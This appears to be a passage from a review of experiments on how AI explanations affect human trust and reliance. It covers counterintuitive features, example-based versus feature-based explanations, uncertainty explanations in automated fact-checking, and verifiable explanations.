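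Experience with AI may also have affected the results of the insect experiment by Nourani and colleagues. Most of its novices studied computing, so they knew little about insects but probably more than most people about image classifiers. If explanations increase trust more among regular AI users, the novices' high trust may have come partly from their computing background. To separate the effects of insect knowledge and AI experience, a study would need to compare entomologists and non-entomologists with similar experience of AI.

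## Explanations that fit or contradict common sense

With the lung scans and butterflies, experts trusted a model more when its explanations matched what they already knew. On everyday subjects, people without training can make the same comparison using common sense. Someone looking at a photograph of a cat expects a classifier to use the ears and whiskers, and may doubt one that seems to use the grass.

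Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested this with 60 students in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. Each student reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. One group saw only the labels. A second also saw boxes around features that people use to recognise the animal, such as its eyes, ears or paws. A third saw boxes around the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and had 14 people rate them beforehand to check that the second group's boxes looked sensible and the third group's looked odd. In each group, the classifier was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half.

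The students then predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new photographs right, this time without labels or boxes. They also estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen the odd boxes predicted significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups, and they estimated significantly lower accuracy than students who had seen only labels. Sensible boxes did not raise perceived accuracy on either measure.

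Nourani and colleagues describe the lower figures as underestimates. All the students could check the labels at a glance, so those who saw odd boxes had the same evidence as the others of how often the classifier had been right. But expecting more mistakes on new photographs is not necessarily wrong, because a classifier that relied on grass could do well on 40 pictures and fail on the next 50 if the backgrounds changed.

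When an explanation clashes with common sense, the model may be using something it should not, or it may have found a real pattern that the person did not know about. This experiment cannot show which applied, because the classifier was simulated and used no features. The boxes also could not help students catch individual mistakes, because each group saw the same kind of box on right and wrong labels.

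### Why "problems" can predict a positive review

An unintuitive feature is an input that predicts the outcome in a direction common sense would not suggest. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, found many such features in classifiers that labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For example, the word "problems" counted towards a positive label and "fit" towards a negative one. Small samples do not explain these results, because the researchers used 200,000 reviews to train each of five classifiers, one per product category. All five performed well on new reviews.

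The classifiers used logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review and converts the total into a probability. They used single words and ignored their order, so "problems" had the same weight in "without any problems" and "nothing but problems".

An invented example with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews illustrates how the word can acquire a positive weight:

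| How the reviewer uses "problems" | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| To report no trouble ("without any problems") | 54 | 4 |
| To report trouble ("problems since the first day") | 6 | 36 |
| Either use | 60 | 40 |

A person who sees the word "problems" alone probably thinks of someone reporting trouble, and six out of seven reviews that use it that way are negative. The classifier cannot separate that use from the other, so it learns only from the totals. Of the 100 reviews that contain the word, 60 are positive, so the odds of a positive review are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With no other words to go on, the classifier would give "problems" a weight of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. In a full classifier, the weight also depends on the other words in the reviews.

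Satisfied buyers may use the word "problems" more often because they have no particular fault to describe and just write that they had no problems. Disappointed buyers can name the fault, such as a leak or a broken clip. Qu and colleagues give a similar explanation for "fit". Buyers expect a car part to fit, so they rarely mention it unless it doesn't. The same word can even predict opposite reviews for different products. "Minutes" predicted positive reviews of car products, which buyers praised for being quick to install, and negative reviews of pet products, which often broke within minutes.

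People understand what these words mean, but they don't know how often satisfied and dissatisfied customers use them. Even someone who has read hundreds of reviews is unlikely to have kept count.

### Judging words by intuition and then with tools

Qu and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who had shopped online and written reviews. In the first phase, each person saw ten words and used intuition to decide whether each was more likely to convey a positive or a negative opinion, or answered "not sure". Across 600 words, these answers had a correlation of 0.91 with estimates from BART, a small language model by current standards. The researchers could therefore use BART to find other words that people would probably consider unintuitive.

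In the second phase, each person judged four such words. They used a slider with no midpoint to say whether the word predicted a positive or a negative review, and described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. They also said whether an AI should treat the word as strong evidence, and rated their confidence in their answers. One group of 50 had no help. The other five groups, also of 50 people, had one or two of these tools:

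- *Examples* were 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word.
- *Patterns* were common phrases containing the word, such as "5 minutes to install", sorted into positive and negative and accompanied by sample reviews.
- The *distribution* was a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative.

Without tools, people chose the right direction 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Just 25% of the time, they chose the right direction and also said that the AI should use the word as strong evidence. The table shows where each tool improved results by a statistically significant amount compared with no tools.

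| Tools | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as evidence | Valid situations described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patterns | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patterns and distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart helped people choose the right direction because it practically gave them the answer. Someone who sees that most reviews containing "problems" are positive can choose "positive" without knowing why. But people who had only the pie chart were no better at describing valid situations, and they did not rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Examples helped people imagine how reviewers use a word, but there were always 25 positive and 25 negative ones, so people could not see which kind was more common.

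Trust increased when people had the pie chart together with either examples or patterns. The pie chart alone made people agree with the AI more often but did not significantly increase trust. Agreement alone therefore probably doesn't explain the increase, even though people saw their own answers beside the AI's before rating their trust. They seem to have needed both evidence that the pattern existed and a reason that made sense to them.

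None of the tools made people more confident in their individual judgements. Average confidence stayed near the middle of the five-point scale, even in groups that gave more right answers.

The researchers included an unintuitive word in the second phase only if removing it significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy, so the right answer to the question about strong evidence was always yes. When people without tools rejected a word, they were therefore rejecting a real pattern. But the study cannot show whether the tools would also help people recognise a bad feature, because a tool that led them to accept every word would have scored just as well.

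Patterns could be especially persuasive because the tool looks for phrases that clearly convey each sentiment, and it might also produce a believable explanation for a word linked to a sentiment only by chance. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues in which participants invented reasons why randomly highlighted words mattered. A stronger test would include some accidental features, such as a reviewer's name, and measure whether people accept the real patterns and reject the accidental ones.

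Adding more explanations does not always correct a misunderstanding. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants first interpreted a curve showing how a prediction changes as one input varies. Some drew conclusions that the curve could not support. When they later saw two other kinds of explanation, they sometimes treated any apparent agreement as confirmation of those conclusions.

### Weighing intuition against the AI's answer

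Qu and colleagues asked only about isolated words. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examined how people decide whether to accept an AI's prediction, using think-aloud sessions with 26 participants. Half used facts such as age, education and occupation to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read short online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor.

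After five practice cases with feedback, participants judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 again, in a different order, with an AI's prediction and an explanation. Ten predictions were right and six were wrong. For eight cases, participants saw a feature-based explanation, which was a bar chart for the income task and highlighted words for the biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

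Chen and colleagues identified three types of intuition in what participants said, including intuition about the outcome. One participant ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver because they knew that hauling private goods can pay well. Participants without a strong view looked more closely at the explanation and, if they found nothing wrong with it, tended to accept the prediction. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI answers based on retrieved documents, also found that some people overlooked explanations when they felt confident about the topic.

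Another type is intuition about which features should matter and by how much. One participant noticed that the AI had highlighted the word "university" but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was probably not a professor by profession. Explanations could also change these intuitions. When the AI predicted "professor" but highlighted medical words, the same participant realised that the person could be a professor of medicine.

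People also had intuitions about the AI's limitations. Some discounted a prediction when the explanation weighted gender heavily, because they knew that models can learn biases. Others became suspicious when the AI had been wrong about the similar people shown as examples.

Any of these intuitions could lead someone to override the AI, but participants overrode it more successfully when they saw examples. The table adds up Chen and colleagues' counts for the two tasks and shows how often participants' final answers were right.

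| | With feature-based explanations | With example-based explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 114 of 130 (88%) | 114 of 130 (88%) |
| AI wrong, participant right when alone | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| AI wrong, participant also wrong when alone | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| All cases in which the AI was wrong | 16 of 78 (21%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |

Participants did equally well with example-based and feature-based explanations when the AI was right, but they did better with examples when it was wrong. Examples therefore made them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. With examples, their overall accuracy was about 71% on both tasks, compared with 60% to 61% when they worked alone and 62.5% for the AI. With feature-based explanations, it was 61% on the income task and 64% on the biography task.

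When the AI was wrong, participants who saw feature-based explanations gave about half as many right answers as they had given alone (16 instead of 31). With example-based explanations, the number fell only slightly, from 38 to 34. Chen and colleagues suggest that highlights and bars interrupted people's own thinking, and one participant complained that the highlighting made them think less. But nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so the prediction itself could have caused much of the drop.

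Most of the examples' advantage seems to have come from showing participants the AI's mistakes on similar cases, which take little knowledge of the subject to notice. In 23 of the 78 cases in which the AI was wrong and participants had examples, it had also been wrong about both similar people. Participants gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 cases. In the other 55, they did so only 14 times, or 25%, which is close to the 21% with feature-based explanations. The warning was also unusually reliable in this small sample, since the AI was never wrong about both similar people when its own prediction was right.

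This may explain why example-based explanations work in some experiments and fail in others. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin chose only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants never saw this kind of warning. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment in which examples led to more overreliance than other explanations when the AI was wrong but highly confident.

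Examples especially helped people who did poorly on their own. The five participants with the lowest scores were right 44% of the time alone, 52.5% with feature-based explanations and 70% with examples. People chosen for their low scores tend to do better on a second attempt whatever help they get, but that would not explain why they did better with examples than with features. The two AI-assisted percentages are each based on only 40 decisions, though.

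Disagreeing with a feature-based explanation could help or harm. In three cases, the AI and the participant's first answer were both wrong, and the participant found the right answer after disagreeing with the explanation's weights. In six others, both had been right and the participant switched to a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues attribute these six mainly to objections to details, such as the exact weight of one fact. With example-based explanations, no participant abandoned a right answer that the AI shared.

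When an explanation clashed with common sense, participants caught some of the AI's errors but also rejected some correct predictions. The numbers are too small to say which is more common. Participants also sometimes accepted a prediction despite disagreeing with its explanation. In ten cases, they had identified a profession correctly on their own but gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's mistaken prediction and the words it highlighted. In four of those cases, they had disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

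Most of Chen and colleagues' participants had technical backgrounds, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people with experience of AI switched to its suggestions less often than others did, both when the suggestions were wrong (32% against 40%) and when they were right (47% against 51%). Chen and colleagues' participants may therefore have been more willing than most people to overrule an AI.

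Participants were not good at recognising which explanations helped them. Eleven preferred the feature-based explanations, often because they were easier to use, but seven of those eleven had been more accurate with examples.

### A diabetes risk that rose as weight fell

Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, let people test a model directly against their expectations. Fifteen people, recruited from the researchers' classmates, colleagues and relatives, used an interface that estimated the risk of type 2 diabetes. It showed a sample patient's risk, the population average and a chart of the factors that raised or lowered the estimate. Participants imagined that the patient's data were their own and could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status to see how the risk changed.

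Some of the changes surprised participants. One expected the risk to fall as weight fell, but it rose, and they said they would trust the system more if it did what they expected. Another was less confident in the system because smoking had no effect and because, at some ages, different weights gave the same risk. A third wondered whether the result for weight was true and planned to look it up.

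The doubts about weight were probably justified. A change in weight often comes with changes in cholesterol and other measurements, but the interface changed only weight. This could create combinations unlike any patient in the training data, and a model's predictions for such combinations can be unreliable. Ngai and colleagues raise this problem but did not test whether it caused the results that surprised people, so some of those results could reflect real patterns.

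The evidence about trust comes from interviews. The researchers did not compare trust in expected and unexpected results, and most participants had backgrounds in science or technology. The study shows that surprising results can make people sceptical, but not how often this happens or whether it improves their decisions.

Ngai and colleagues recommend explaining counterintuitive results. This is good advice when the pattern is real, as with the words Qu and colleagues studied. But if the result comes from a patient who could not exist, a persuasive explanation would remove a justified doubt. Developers should check an odd result before they explain it.

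### When a clash points to an error

In a well-known early experiment, explanations that clashed with common sense exposed a faulty model. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They deliberately used photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 suggested that it might be using snow. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The same students answered both times, so some might have worked it out on a second look without the explanations.

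Another experiment in the paper suggests that people can find such faults without technical training. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94.0% of test posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects. It had learned from accidental details such as authors' names. Crowd workers saw the words it relied on and marked those they thought it should ignore. The researchers then removed these words and retrained the classifier. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, and after three rounds the classifier was much more accurate on the web pages.

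Common sense worked here because most of the odd-looking words were useful only by accident, in one collection. If people deleted odd-looking words from Qu and colleagues' classifiers, they might remove "problems" and "fit" and make the classifiers worse. An odd feature looks much the same to a reader in both situations. Like expert knowledge, common sense helps only if odd-looking explanations tend to accompany errors, and none of these studies measured how often they do.

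A calculation illustrates why it matters. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its explanation looks odd for 8 of the 20 wrong answers (40%) and for 16 of the 80 right ones (20%). Oddness is then a real warning sign, because it is twice as common among the wrong answers. Yet 16 of the 24 odd-looking answers are right, and a person who rejected them all would lose 16 right answers to catch 8 wrong ones. In general,

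odds that an odd-looking answer is wrong = (wrong answers ÷ right answers) × (share of wrong answers that look odd ÷ share of right answers that look odd).

Here the odds that an answer with an odd explanation is wrong are 20/80 × 40/20, or 1 to 2. With an AI this accurate, rejecting every such answer would help only if odd explanations were more than four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Below that level, people would do better to treat an odd explanation as a reason to check the answer.

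Checking an explanation can be difficult because a pattern can be real and still lead to a bad decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher.

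The researchers noticed the problem because the rule contradicted what they knew about asthma. Testing the rule on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because asthma predicted survival in those records too. Qu and colleagues tested whether removing a word made the classifier less accurate on similar reviews, and their test has the same limitation. It shows that a pattern holds in similar data, but not that the pattern will hold elsewhere or that it suits a particular decision. The pneumonia project avoided neural networks, its most accurate models, because nobody could inspect them for other rules like the one about asthma.

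People relying on common sense can also overlook a sign that an AI is flawed. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. The explanation for each judgement was five other photographs that the AI treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was relying on scenery unrelated to the danger. Participants had watched a video warning that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. They still rated the AI about the same whether the backgrounds matched (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Forty of the 59 showed little or no preference, 14 preferred matching backgrounds and only 5 preferred varied ones.

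The snow was probably easier to notice because LIME highlighted it directly and the students had studied machine learning. Müller and Klausing's participants had to notice that several photographs had the same background and then realise that this was a bad sign. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may give people no reason for doubt. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures how often people accept wrong answers that come with language models' explanations.

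## Fact-checking when people can inspect the evidence

In the experiments on common sense, people could usually compare an odd explanation only with their own expectations. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), participants could also open the documents behind the AI's answer. Each of the 208 crowd workers saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small language model now well behind the best systems, had read each claim with two short pieces of evidence and judged it true or false.

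The researchers chose four correct verdicts and four wrong ones. In each group, two verdicts had a certainty score above 50% and two had a score below 50%.

| Claim (shortened) | AI's verdict | AI's certainty | Was the AI right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% of Americans and 82% of gun owners support background checks for all gun buyers | True | 76% | Yes |
| A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas | False | 67% | Yes |
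| A scone can equal a third of one's recommended daily calories | True | 35% | Yes |
| A windmill may never generate the energy invested in building it | False | 31% | Yes |
| All tea bags contain harmful microplastics | True | 73% | No |
| Lagan Valley is one of Northern Ireland's least wooded areas, particularly for ancient woodland | False | 78% | No |
| Cristiano Ronaldo was the only captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020 | True | 29% | No |
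| The top issue for college students is the economy | False | 49% | No |

In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether they believed each claim, but people read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore had participants choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research instead, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

Each participant saw one kind of explanation throughout. The group without explanations saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty score. Verdict explanations gave reasons for the verdict and quoted the evidence. Uncertainty explanations listed passages that had raised or lowered the AI's certainty.

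The two kinds of explanation could give very different impressions of the same wrong verdict. In the tea bag example, the verdict explanation quoted a passage saying the "vast majority" of brands use mesh bags containing plastic. The uncertainty explanation quoted a passage saying "not all tea bags", and all three of its points counted against the AI's verdict.

### How to explain an AI's uncertainty

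Warren and colleagues produced the uncertainty explanations with a method called CLUE, which Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, had developed. CLUE first measures how evenly the model divides its probability among three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The measure is entropy,

u = −Σ P(label) × ln P(label).

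Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.39. Probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10, which means the model rates the three options as almost equally likely.

Next, CLUE looks for related phrases in the claim and the two pieces of evidence. It compares the claim with each piece, and the two pieces with each other, using the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. An algorithm groups words with strong links between the texts and joins neighbouring words in a group into a phrase. A second language model, GPT-4o, then labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

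Finally, CLUE puts the three pairs with the strongest links into a prompt and asks the first model for a verdict and an explanation of its certainty. One version also reduces the influence of all other words while the model writes.

One example in the prompt is the claim that Winston Churchill said, "A pessimist sees the difficulty in every opportunity." The first piece of evidence attributes the line to a clergyman, the Rev. F. W. Cole, and the second attributes it to Churchill, so the two conflict. Because the explanation names both men, a reader knows what to look up, which a certainty score alone would not make clear.

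CLUE can also quote a phrase without the words that give it meaning. For the windmill claim, the evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said windmills never repay the energy used to build them. The explanation first quoted the whole headline as contradicting the claim, then quoted only the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as agreeing with it. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs of phrases from another dataset and found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague phrase, such as "D" for "vitamin D".

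To test whether the explanations faithfully reflected the model's uncertainty, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the texts. The more an inserted word changes the entropy, the more often a faithful explanation should mention it. With ordinary prompting, the correlation was slightly negative for all three models and both datasets, between −0.03 and −0.13. The better version of CLUE raised it to between 0.02 and 0.10, which is still weak.

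Twelve people also ranked explanations from ordinary prompting and from the two versions of CLUE. CLUE's explanations came first for overall quality 68% of the time, against 33% for ordinary prompting. The 68% appears to combine both versions of CLUE, and one of the two would come first about 67% of the time if people ranked the three explanations at random. If so, the result is weak evidence for the consistent preference that Sun and colleagues describe. CLUE's 73% for helpfulness is only slightly above chance, and the raters agreed little with one another.

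The percentages that Warren and colleagues showed participants were also easy to misread. Each score came from the entropy and wasn't the probability of the verdict. A score of 31%, for example, can't be that probability if the model chose the most likely of three labels, because that label must have a probability of at least 33%. Participants learned only that a higher score meant more confidence in the verdict, and someone who sees "False, with 31% certainty" might conclude that the claim is probably true.

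### What people used and what they accepted

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was correct | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Appropriate decisions | 68.7% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Reported using the evidence | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
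| Reported using the explanation | 34.4% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1–7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |

The third row counts a decision as appropriate if the person used a correct verdict or chose more research for a wrong one. This is the closest available measure of accuracy, and the three groups scored almost the same on it. They also distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones nearly equally well, with a d′ of about 1.0 in each group.

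Warren and colleagues expected the uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance. People who saw them used wrong verdicts about 7 percentage points less often than people who saw verdict explanations, but they also used correct verdicts less often. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdicts. With about 70 people in each group and only four wrong verdicts, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

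Participants in all three groups relied heavily on the evidence. Overall, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. People with explanations opened fewer documents than people without them but made about as many appropriate decisions. The explanations quoted the evidence at length, so some people may not have needed to open the documents.

This also helps explain why the explanations did not improve decisions. Participants could read for themselves most of what the explanations contained, so Guo and colleagues' point about explanations derived from the input applies here.

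It is hard to say how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had access to it. Warren and colleagues write that this access enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully, but testing that claim would require a group without the evidence.

The group without explanations gave a surprisingly high usefulness rating, 4.70 out of 7, to a sentence that repeated what the screen already showed. Verdict explanations scored only 0.42 points higher, though the difference was significant. Uncertainty explanations did not score significantly higher than no explanation.

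The AI's certainty scores influenced people even though they did not indicate which verdicts were correct in this set of claims. The wrong verdict on Lagan Valley, for example, had the highest score. Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. They were also slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high.

People who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43). They also reported using the explanations somewhat more (0.26) and the evidence somewhat less (−0.29). Distrust may lead people to check the evidence, or checking may reveal mistakes and reduce trust. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so they cannot separate these possibilities. In the later version of the paper reprinted in Sun's thesis, they call this attitude "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

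### When an explanation seemed flawed

Participants described in their own words how they had used the information. Many who saw explanations treated them as summaries and compared them with the documents. When they didn't match, some concluded that the AI had misread the evidence. One person wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others looked for faulty arguments or used the listed sources of uncertainty to decide when to trust the AI less.

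Both explanations of the Ronaldo claim contained errors that readers could notice. The verdict explanation quoted a sentence saying that he was "among many other captains who wore normal armbands" as support for the claim that he was the only one. A reader could reject the verdict without opening either document. The uncertainty explanation quoted the same sentence as evidence against the claim but attributed it to the wrong document, which could confuse anyone who tried to check it.

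People turned to the evidence when an explanation didn't give them enough information. In the group without explanations, nearly everyone who commented mentioned using the evidence, and some took a low certainty score as a reason to be sceptical. In the uncertainty group, some people found the explanations contradictory and confusing. This is understandable for a claim like the one about tea bags, where the AI was 73% certain of its verdict even though every reason listed counted against that verdict.

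The documents did not name their sources. Participants complained about this and tried to judge reliability from the format, the language and especially the presence of statistics. One said they usually sided with the AI when they saw numbers from respectable sources, although nothing on the screen showed that a source was respectable. The researchers had told participants to assume the evidence was reasonably reliable, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise bad evidence.

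These comments show what some people did, but not how often it worked. Warren and colleagues do not report whether people opened more documents after reading a flawed explanation. They asked people who wanted more research whether the AI was wrong or the information was insufficient, but do not report how many gave each answer.

### Claims people had met before

After the task, participants reported how familiar they had been with each claim before the experiment. They had no knowledge of the claim in 58% of cases, limited knowledge (they had come across something similar) in 25%, some knowledge in 14% and full knowledge (they had been sure whether it was true) in 2.5%.

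| Explanation | Knowledge of the claim | Judgements | Used the AI's verdict | Confidence (1–7) | Usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 230 | 53.5% | 5.78 | 4.83 |
| None | No knowledge | 322 | 55.7% | 5.79 | 4.60 |
| Verdict | Any | 206 | 55.3% | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Verdict | No knowledge | 338 | 59.2% | 5.73 | 5.24 |
| Uncertainty | Any | 258 | 50.8% | 5.86 | 4.96 |
| Uncertainty | No knowledge | 302 | 52.6% | 5.71 | 4.99 |

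Familiarity made almost no difference to confidence. Without explanations, average confidence was 5.78 for claims people knew something about and 5.79 for claims that were new to them. People were slightly less confident about familiar claims than new ones when they saw verdict explanations, and slightly more confident when they saw uncertainty explanations. These results are evidence against a general rule that people are more confident in their judgements about familiar material.

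Verdict explanations were significantly more useful than no explanation only for claims people knew nothing about. The difference was 0.64 points for those claims and 0.21 for the others. This makes sense if people with some knowledge need less help, but Warren and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the first difference is significantly larger than the second.

Familiarity also had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts. But the figures combine correct and wrong verdicts, so they could hide an important difference in how well people told the two apart. In Ford and Keane's experiment, people agreed with the AI about as often on unfamiliar digits as on familiar ones, but they were much worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

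The experiment was designed to limit the influence of familiarity. Warren and colleagues replaced claims that seemed too familiar in early trials and told participants to disregard what they already knew. People still reported using their own knowledge more when they had some, but they were sure of the truth in only about 40 of more than 1,600 judgements. People can also be familiar with a claim without understanding its subject. For example, someone may have seen the windmill claim online many times and still know nothing about how much energy it takes to build a turbine.

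Access to the evidence may have mattered more than these other factors. A person who can read that the largest scone in a survey contained 38% of a woman's recommended daily calories doesn't need to have heard the claim before to judge it. In experiments without documents to consult, people have to rely on what they already know.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. By improvement, Fok and Weld mean complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, because an explanation that misrepresents how the AI found its answer can still help if it shows that the answer is right.

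The main example is a maze. An AI predicts whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation highlights one. Finding a route may take a long search, but following the highlighted one takes seconds. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is certainly yes. The person can accept the answers that pass this check and spend time only on the rest. The person and the AI together can then do better than the person alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person.

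Checking a highlighted route can confirm that a route exists, but not that there is none. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist. When an AI correctly predicts that there is no route, it has no comparable evidence to show.

A small change to the question can also make the same explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI says which is closest. Highlighting the route to that exit doesn't show how far away the others are. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would help. Even then, the person would have to trust that each route is the shortest to its exit, or search for a shorter one.

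The kind of explanation matters less than whether it settles the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to settle where he was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't settle whether a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. They classify the explanations in five of these as letting people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The explanations in the other 24 did not allow verification. In 21 of those, the team failed to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In the remaining three it succeeded, but the AI's answer and confidence score had been enough to achieve this without the explanation.

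Such a clean division deserves some suspicion because Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, apparently knowing how each experiment had turned out. They counted free-text reasons as verifiable in trivia questions but not in another experiment with questions about long documents. These judgements may be sensible, but a stronger test would ask people who had not seen the results to classify the explanations.

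### When the evidence is incomplete

A maze contains everything needed to answer the question, but the evidence for a factual claim is often incomplete. Warren and colleagues' materials show how this affects what a person can verify.

A reader who checked an explanation of the scone claim against the first document alone could confirm every quotation and still reach the wrong conclusion. That document says that an average scone contains a fifth of a woman's recommended daily calories and a sixth of a man's, which makes the claim's figure of a third look exaggerated. Only the second document gives the figures for the largest scone, 38% for a woman and 30% for a man.

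The evidence on the Lagan Valley claim was incomplete even with both documents. One described a riverside path. The other concluded that the valley is among Northern Ireland's least wooded areas, but its figures were for council areas and not the valley itself. Neither gave figures for ancient woodland, which the claim mentions. The AI's explanation of its verdict mentioned this gap, but missing figures are a reason to judge the evidence insufficient rather than the claim false.

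A careful reader could tell that the documents did not justify the AI's verdict, but could not verify the whole claim. The option to do more research suited this situation well, because a reader who could answer only "true" or "false" would have had to guess.

Fok and Weld's argument can account for such cases. They draw on psychological research into how one member of a group convinces the others of a correct answer. Two of the conditions are that the group has enough information to solve the problem and that members who can't solve it know enough to recognise the solution. An explanation that quotes incomplete evidence fails the first condition, however clear it is, but checking it can still be worthwhile if the person discovers what is missing.

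CLUE explains uncertainty through agreements and conflicts in the evidence. It does not cover insufficient evidence, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge is a separate cause of uncertainty. If two documents agree but omit the deciding fact, such an explanation could make the case look stronger than it is.

For some questions, no further document would help. Fok and Weld give the example of reoffending, which depends partly on events that have not happened yet. They also imagine an AI making the same prediction for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition of overreliance, accepting the prediction is a mistake in one case but not the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge whether the person relied on whoever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. That standard is fairer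 when information is missing, but it requires a good estimate of how often the person and the AI are each right on similar cases.

### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Outside experiments, evidence usually appears as links below a chatbot's answer, and people may not open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of 308 participants never clicked a source, although each had links on four of the eight questions. Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same page as the claim, one click away, and their explanations referred to it directly. These differences are probably much of the reason their participants used the evidence more, though the task and instructions also drew attention to it.

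Links made people more confident whether or not the answer was right. Participants rated confidence in their own answers from 1 to 7:

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Confidence, AI right | Confidence, AI wrong | Participants correct, AI right | Participants correct, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 4.92 | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 5.26 | 5.47 | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 5.50 | 5.43 | 73.4% | 31.8% |
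| Explanation and sources | 5.83 | 5.61 | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When the AI was wrong, sources alone raised confidence by half a point, and more than two thirds of participants still gave the wrong answer. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Sources helped less when an explanation was added, with the share of people who avoided the AI's mistake falling from 31.8% to 23.1%.

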